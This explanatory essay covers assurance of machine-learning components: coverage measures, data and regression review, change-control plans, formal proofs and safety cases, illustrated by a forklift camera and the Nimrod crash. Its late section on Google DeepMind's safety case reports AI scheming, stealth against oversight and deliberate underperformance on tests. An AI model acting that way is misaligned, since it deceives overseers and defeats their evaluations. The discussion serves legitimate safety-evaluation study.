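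Other studies mostly agree. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found few significant positive correlations between several coverage measures and the number of faults found. Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to networks. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) explains that the tests must then check how simpler features affect more complex ones. In a small experiment with 200 test sets, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found a correlation of −0.54 between one such measure and the share of images altered to fool the network.

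An example from Pei and colleagues helps explain why neuron coverage is a poor guide. They imagine a network with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, which mistakes a clown's face for a car. Testing it on an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons but miss the mistake, which appears only when both are active at once. Covering every line of code is at least a necessary step, because a test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs, but covering every neuron has no such clear connection to finding a network's faults.

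More elaborate measures have introduced new problems. Neural Coverage, for example, uses the variance of neurons' outputs and how those outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that its value can fall when testers add tests. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger test set checks everything the smaller one did. The measure's designers suggested counting new tests only if they raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

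Kim and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of judging coverage measures by counting adversarial images as faults. A forklift manufacturer is more worried about ordinary people the camera misses, so the negative results are less conclusive than they look. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) did find that tests covering more of a network's "critical pathways" failed more often. That could help testers decide where to look for faults, but it doesn't show that they have looked everywhere.

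### Reviewing the data

Training turns data into weights, so the data set is the nearest thing to source code that people can read. Reviewers of the forklift's data could check:

- whether labellers marked every person, including those who are half hidden;
- whether the labelling instructions settle awkward cases, such as a person's reflection in a window;
- where each image came from, and whether frames from one recording appear in both the training and test sets;
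- whether the images meet the data requirements for pose, clothing, occlusion and light;
- whether some accidental clue gives the answer away, such as people appearing only in brightly lit aisles.

The team can restore part of the traceability that code review provides by linking each image to a data requirement, and each data requirement to a hazard. The links can't extend to the weights, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

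Even well-known test sets contain many labelling errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspect labels in ten popular test sets, then had people check them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. Correcting them did not change the ranking of the models, which is reassuring for someone choosing between two cameras, but an assessor needs the actual miss rate. If the camera misses 5 people in 1,000, a test set with that label error rate would contain more than six labelling errors for every camera error.

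Labelling errors are especially harmful if the labellers and the camera tend to miss the same people. Suppose 1,000 test images each contain one person, and the labellers overlook the ten people who are hardest to see. The camera misses 5 of the 990 labelled people and 8 of the other ten. The measured miss rate is 0.5 per cent, but the true rate is 1.3 per cent. An algorithm that flags disagreements between the labels and the camera's output wouldn't catch those eight images, because neither records a person.

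Pei and colleagues tried a different way to find bad labels. They relabelled 30 per cent of the handwritten nines in a training set as ones, then trained one network on the altered data and another on the original. They generated images on which the two networks disagreed and looked for similar images in the training set, which identified 95.6 per cent of the bad labels. But this required a network trained on clean data, and a team that already had one would have little use for the network trained on the altered data.

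Reviewers can't tell what a network learned just by checking its training data, even if the data set is perfectly clean. If nearly everyone in the images is standing, a network that detects tall, narrow shapes can fit the labels almost as well as one that detects people, but it may miss a crouching worker and put them in danger. This can happen even though every label is right. Training on the same data can also produce many different networks, so the data alone doesn't determine how the one in the truck will behave.

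Data review is also a weak way to find functions nobody asked for. It can reveal examples that would teach an unwanted behaviour, but a network may behave strangely on inputs unlike any of its training examples. Interpretability tools sometimes find such behaviour, though they can't yet show that none exists. Theoretical work has also shown that someone can tamper with a model in ways that inspection can't detect.

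### Comparing two versions of a network

Programmers review a change by comparing the old and new versions line by line. With weights, the size of the difference is a poor guide to its effect. Take the earlier two-node network:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

If retraining swapped the two nodes, every weight in the first layer would be different, but y would be the same for every x. If it changed only the −1 in the first node to −0.9, the comparison would show one small edit, but y would change for every x above 0.45. A reviewer could work out these effects for two nodes, but not for a network with millions of weights.

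Small changes to the training data can also have visible effects. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small network that reads handwritten digits and had originally learned from 60,000 images. When the number of training images differed by only 100, DeepXplore took about 616 steps of adjusting the pixels to find inputs on which the two versions disagreed. When it differed by a single image, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps, though one may still exist.

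Regression testing lets engineers compare a model's results instead of its weights, but they need to compare those results person by person as well as in total. Suppose the old camera missed 5 people out of 1,000 and the retrained one misses 4. The retrained camera may have detected four of the people the old one missed and missed three the old one detected. If all three are in wheelchairs, the team should probably reject the update. The same pattern appeared in the Norwegian breast-screening comparison, where an update improved the total but some cancers lost their top risk score.

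Regression tests can also put an upper bound on how much the update has broken. If the new camera detects all of 3,000 people whom the old one detected, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the people the old one would detect. This bound applies only to the conditions the sample represents.

### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical device manufacturers may also need a regulator to approve each significant change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an alternative in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance on updates to devices that use AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them,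 and assess their impact. Manufacturers can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance also sets out which changes still need an application.

For example, the maker of a network that reads breast scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company could state in the plan that the network's purpose will stay the same and that it will release an update only if the retrained network finds enough cancers in a fixed set of old scans. The regulator would judge the plan and its tests before seeing the new weights. This seems sensible because the regulator would learn very little from examining the weights.

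The tests in the plan are then almost the only check on an update, and small losses can add up. Suppose a forklift manufacturer had a similar plan that let each update miss up to 0.1 percentage points more people than the version before. A camera that started out missing 0.5 per cent of people could miss 1.5 per cent after ten updates, even though every update passed its tests. The manufacturer can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the assessor originally approved.

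### Machine-checked proofs for ordinary code

Assurance for ordinary code has meanwhile become much stronger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it fail. It then went further than any amount of testing could:

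1. The team turned each fuzz test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. The compiled program must end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and sometimes had to fix bugs in the library first.
3. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs run to about 180 million lines. It also says Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression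 method, follows its published specification.

Reviewers can concentrate on whether the statement is the right one and whether the model of the computer is realistic. They don't need to review the 180 million lines, which no person could do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Anthropic's proofs, for example, don't cover multithreaded programs or hardware faults.

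Other projects are extending what such proofs can cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more widely used than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's project. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) use AI agents to verify the core of a small operating system, with a formal model that includes interrupts and power failures.

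A proof that a program never crashes also doesn't show that it does the right thing. If the forklift's speed rule had "and" in place of "or", the program would run without crashing while the truck drove at someone. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. People still have to decide what the speed rule should do, but once they have written that down, a proof can cover every case.

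### The code around the forklift's camera

Engineers can write precise specifications for most of the software around the truck's camera, including the speed rule, the brake controller and the switch that blocks unsafe commands. They can also specify the program that runs the network. But a proof that this program computes the network's output correctly would hold for any weights, so it wouldn't show that the output is right.

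In the earlier fault tree, the benefit of better code depends on where the truck is. Suppose, generously, that proofs made the scanner and brakes 100 times as dependable. In an open aisle, where either they or the camera can prevent a collision, the risk would fall from one in 2 million encounters to one in 200 million, if the failures are independent. Near the racks, where the truck needs both, the risk would fall by only about 2 per cent, because nearly all of it comes from the camera.

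Easier proofs strengthen the case for designs in which conventional code can prevent harm by itself. They may also let engineers use more capable backup controllers, which engineers have kept simple partly because verifying them took so much work. They don't help much with a monitor that has to recognise people, because there is no complete specification to prove that it meets.

### Testing the substitutes

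It is fairer to compare these substitutes with what else a team could do in the same time than to expect perfection. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that even for ordinary code, researchers have found that coverage may not correlate with the number of defects found.

Researchers could train many person detectors and give some of them realistic flaws, such as training labels that miss crouching people, an accidental clue in the background, or retraining that worsened detection in dim light. Several teams would examine the detectors without knowing which were flawed. One team would review the data, another would use a coverage measure to choose tests, and a third would compare versions with regression tests. A control group would spend the same number of hours photographing more people and testing the detectors on the pictures. The researchers would count how many flawed detectors each team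 caught and how many sound ones it rejected.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If a team caught all of ten flawed detectors, it could be 95 per cent confident only that its method catches at least 74 per cent of such flaws. To raise that 74 per cent to 95, it would have to catch about 60 out of 60. The team should then try the detectors in warehouses not used for training or testing, to see whether those that passed review miss fewer people. If a coverage measure were no better than the extra photographs at catching flaws or at identifying detectors that miss fewer people, engineers would have no good reason to put it in a safety case.

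## Can a safety case be sound when some evidence is missing?

A safety case is limited to the evidence that the other barriers supply. For the forklift, that evidence is much weaker for the camera than for the scanner and brakes, but the manufacturer has to cover all three in one argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Inspectors once mainly checked that a manufacturer had followed detailed rules. Kelly (2003) describes how European regulators then shifted responsibility to developers and operators, who had to argue that their systems were acceptably safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the modern form of these arguments to work in the 1990s at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard, which drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's study of informal logic. A full safety case contains five kinds of element:

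- A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the scanner stops the truck in time".
- An argument explains why smaller claims, or pieces of evidence, support a larger claim.
- Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument needs but leaves unproved.
- A defeater is a reason the argument might fail.

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which York researchers developed, rectangles hold the claims and circles hold the evidence. Adelard's notation, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), serves the same purpose with different shapes.

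### A case for the forklift

The manufacturer wants to claim that the truck will not injure anyone by running into them. The hardest situation is when someone steps out from between the racks 1.5 metres ahead. A short safety case needs three claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list includes every likely way to hit this person | Records of the hazard analysis and of near misses | Staff report near misses | Nobody thought of a person bending down behind a pallet |
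| The camera slows the truck to 1 metre per second in time | 995 people detected in 1,000 test images | The images resemble this warehouse | The labellers overlooked the same people as the camera |
| The scanner and brakes stop the truck from that speed | Scanner certificate, reviewed code, brake tests with a dummy | The load is within its limit | A technician drew the protective field too small |

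The argument is that the truck can hit this person only if at least one of the three claims is false. So the top claim can't be stronger than the weakest row. In an open aisle, the camera and the scanner back each other up, unless something like dust disables both.

Suppose the test score is the only support for the camera's row. Five misses in 1,000 images suggests a miss rate of one in 200. But with so few misses, the true rate could be as high as 1.05 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if the images perfectly represent the warehouse. If the scanner and brakes fail once in 10,000 times, as in the earlier fault tree, the truck could hit about one in 95 of the people who step out.

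The manufacturer first claimed that the truck will not injure anyone. It can now claim only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the truck will hit at most one in 95 people who step out from between the racks, in warehouses like those in the test images and with this version of the weights. Records from a process such as AMLAS would help to show that the images resemble this warehouse, but they would not lower the one-in-95 limit.

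The manufacturer can also apply the earlier limit of about 1.4 metres per second past every gap, so that the truck can stop in time without the camera. The camera's row then drops out, and the risk in this situation falls to about one in 10,000. The evidence about the camera is as thin as before, but the top claim no longer depends on it. So a safety case can be sound with evidence missing if the manufacturer either claims less or changes the machine so that the case doesn't need that evidence.

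### From code to weights

An engineer could draw the same table for a detector programmed by hand. The format survives the shift to learned weights easily because the notation links claims to evidence without restricting how engineers build the component or what form the evidence takes.

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, uses this flexibility. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe sensors, a design method or a number of test miles. It includes long lists of prompts covering hazards and pitfalls that developers might forget, and an independent assessor checks the case. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to specific claims. On the forklift, the log of scanner stops could provide an indicator for the claim about the camera. However, UL 4600 sets no acceptable failure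 rate, so two manufacturers could both comply while setting very different targets.

The University of York has published templates for safety arguments. AMLAS covers the learned component, and SACE, from 2022, covers the whole autonomous machine in its surroundings. Developers who follow SACE must argue, among other things, that the machine stays safe when it leaves its intended operating context. The forklift's manufacturer would need this argument to cover a forklift that strays into a dim cold store.

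The content of a safety case transfers to AI systems less well than the format. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and contrasted conventional safety cases with those for AI systems. In a conventional case, engineers use design verification, test coverage and proofs to show that the system matches a fixed specification. Developers of AI systems often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they have to argue from its observed behaviour. Lee and colleagues propose templates in which developers state the conditions on each claim, the type of reasoning behind it and the changes that would make them revise it.

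These templates include arguments by comparison. The manufacturer might argue that the forklift hits fewer people than manually driven ones do, an argument that doesn't require a complete specification. But Lee and colleagues point out that many of the people and systems used as baselines never received formal certification. They also list comparisons without a stated threshold as a weakness of current practice.

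Some of the problems Lee and colleagues describe don't affect the forklift. For example, a supplier can update a language model inside another company's product without notice, but the forklift's weights stay the same until its manufacturer replaces them. Lee and colleagues also make conventional safety cases sound more static than their designers intended. Habli and colleagues quote guidance from 2000 that work on the safety case should continue throughout the system's lifetime.

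### Searching for defeaters

A safety case can have evidence for every claim and still convince only people who already believed its conclusion. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby described in 2021, therefore includes a search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

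A defeater can attack the camera's row of the table in three places:

- The claim may be false, for instance because the camera misses people in wheelchairs.
- The evidence may be wrong, because some of the 1,000 labels contain mistakes.
- The step from evidence to claim may fail. If every image came from one warehouse, the score could be correct and the claim about another warehouse could still be false.

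Engineers can remove a defeater with new evidence or a change to the design. Otherwise they record it as a residual doubt and assess the risk, and someone with the authority to do so must accept that risk.

They should also state how confident they are in the top claim. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of the hazard list, 95 per cent sure of the scanner and brakes, and 60 per cent sure of the camera. The top claim needs all three, so confidence in it is between 50 and 60 per cent. If the speed limit makes the camera's row unnecessary, the minimum rises to 90 per cent.

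The numbers that go into this calculation are its weak point. NASA (2016) reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found little evidence that they give trustworthy results. The simple version above is still useful for showing which row limits the rest, even if nobody treats the 60 per cent as exact.

The people who approve a machine also have to understand its safety case. Writing a good one used to be fairly reliable evidence of that understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this may no longer hold, because developers work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

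Barrett and colleagues want developers to list the simplifications in a case and show that each is true enough for the decision. For instance, the forklift's stopping-distance formula assumes constant deceleration. Real brakes don't slow the truck at a constant rate, but the assumption is acceptable if the truck never needs more distance than the formula predicts. The decision-maker would also write a short case that they understand the argument, supported by tests of whether they can explain, predict and challenge it. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for two scenarios, one involving a fictional robot company, but have not yet tried them.

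### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, published in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the manufacturer wrote it without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, very few of whom knew it existed. When the manufacturer handed it over during a slide presentation, 40 per cent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled.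 One of these risks, fuel close to hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression, destroyed the aircraft.

Engineers could inspect every part of the Nimrod, unlike the forklift's camera, and could have found the danger by tracing the pipes. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave found a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases in general. They were too long and obscurely worded. Consultants wrote many of them, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft. Auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Most importantly, the cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave adds that a GSN diagram can encourage this, since its top goal is the conclusion the writer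 wants to reach.

The review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The same complaint underlies a recommendation in the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that safety cases go back to being documents for the operators' own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

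### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, generalized the lesson of the Nimrod in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will give less weight to evidence that it isn't. An engineer who wants to show that the forklift's camera works will photograph people walking down the aisles, while one who wants to show that it fails will ask a colleague in dark clothes to crouch behind a pallet. Leveson recommends that engineers normally try to show that the system is unsafe.

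In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, concluding from earlier research that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

The main reply is that someone other than its writer should challenge a safety case. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger but says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging each case. Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. Leveson gave no source for it, and Wilkinson says published North Sea data don't support it. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore rules and so is hardly neutral, but Leveson's claim still needs data to support it.

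Leveson also compared safety cases unfavourably with the American nuclear submarine programme, which relies more on detailed rules. Wilkinson answers that one navy operates a few similar classes of submarine, while many companies operate oil platforms that differ widely in design and risk. Driverless machines are probably more like the platforms in this respect.

A regulator who reads a developer's argument might adopt the developer's way of thinking. Andrew Rae attributes this worry to Leveson in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, because anyone who checks a developer's evidence risks the same bias, with or without a safety case.

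Independent review doesn't always work, though. *The Nimrod Review* records that QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case. An outside reviewer needs enough time and access to find the open risks, and enough authority to reject a case that contains them.

### Do safety cases improve safety?

The evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, according to Habli and colleagues, who work at York and might be expected to defend the method. The evidence consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects. They add that nobody has determined the value of most other safety activities either.

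Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some companies, the safety case was their first structured look at their own operations. The findings on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These findings are mostly perceptions and don't show whether fewer people died.

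*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the first documented attempt to use safety cases in healthcare. Writing the cases helped clinical teams notice hazards they had overlooked, but it took scarce skills and time, and front-line staff could not fix some of the problems they found.

Even if safety cases have a clear benefit, engineers might achieve more by spending the time on something else. A forklift team that spends three months on its safety case could instead have photographed more people or followed a stricter set of rules. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with rival methods and to explain how writing a safety case changes what engineers do.

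### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Several developers of general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have written safety cases into their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, also at York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but omit much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that these safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The cases typically argue that the model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of its safety case. Feakins and colleagues want evidence from every stage of a model's development and use, including what developers removed from the training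 data, how they trained the model and how they monitor it after release. They also want developers to say which risks remain and who has accepted them.

Their example is a GSN tree with one branch for a model that hides its real aims and another for a model that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Each branch has evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring. The goal at the top, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, is far broader than a claim about one truck in one warehouse. Khlaaf's objection that nobody can assess a model's risks without a defined use still seems to apply.

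Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. A good safety case does this, but Greenblatt's objection applies fairly well to the Nimrod case.

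Companies that build products on these models have a practical difficulty too, as Barrett and colleagues report that developers of frontier models don't currently give customers a safety case for the model as a component. If a warehouse used a language model to assign routes to its forklifts, its engineers would have to leave the model's branch of their safety case empty and design the forklifts so that no assigned route could lead to a collision.

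### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm within the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two main claims:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and how people oversee it) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
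2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both claims are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines whether they are. Six reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, using Assurance 2.0. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but they could not find several things that a safety engineer would expect:

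- a definition of "severe harm", or a target for how unlikely it should be
- a structured hazard analysis, since DeepMind described three threats in prose without rating their severity or probability, or arguing that the list was complete
- a classification of how critical the system is, and so how strong the evidence must be
- a verification plan that ties each test to a safety requirement and a level of confidence
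- a description of the whole system, including its tools, memory and monitors
- a summary of the remaining risk, and measurable conditions under which the case would expire

DeepMind may have some of these documents but not have published them. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company used the case to decide whether to deploy or meant it as research, for which these standards would be too strict. They note that the gaps are typical of the field.

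The reviewers challenged the first claim with counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both required privileged access and weak checks, but no stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents. But the CrowdStrike failure still casts doubt on DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

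For the second claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original case. In one, they pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on the tests.

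For both Gemini and the forklift's camera, a sound result on a limited set of tests has to support a claim about behaviour in service. The forklift's manufacturer can back up that claim with a speed limit and a scanner. DeepMind's equivalent would be human oversight, but the reviewers found that the published case doesn't describe it in enough detail to assess.

### Checking safety cases against service records

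A controlled trial of safety cases is unlikely, because few companies would pay to develop the same system's safety argument twice. But a safety case contains many predictions, and service records can show which were right. In the forklift's case, for example, the camera's predicted miss rate is no more than 1.05 per cent, or at most about 21 misses in 2,000 encounters near the racks. If fixed cameras in the warehouse recorded 60, the claim would be false, even if no one had been close enough to get hurt.

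Researchers could collect several hundred such claims from different machines, with the stated confidence in each, before the machines enter service. Of 200 claims that engineers made with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about ten should prove false. If 40 did, and most of the errors made the machines look safer than they were, that would be strong evidence for Leveson's view. The researchers could then compare cases whose writers had searched for defeaters, or faced an outside reviewer's counter-case, with cases that had undergone neither check. If errors were just as common in both groups, independent challenge would be a weaker answer to Leveson than its supporters believe.

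They should also check each incident against the hazard list and assumptions in the case, and compare incident rates with those of similar machines approved under detailed rules. Testing a top claim about rare deaths may take decades, but assumptions about lighting, floors and staff behaviour can fail within weeks. The main obstacle is that companies rarely publish their safety cases. A regulator that already receives them could do the scoring in confidence and publish only the totals.
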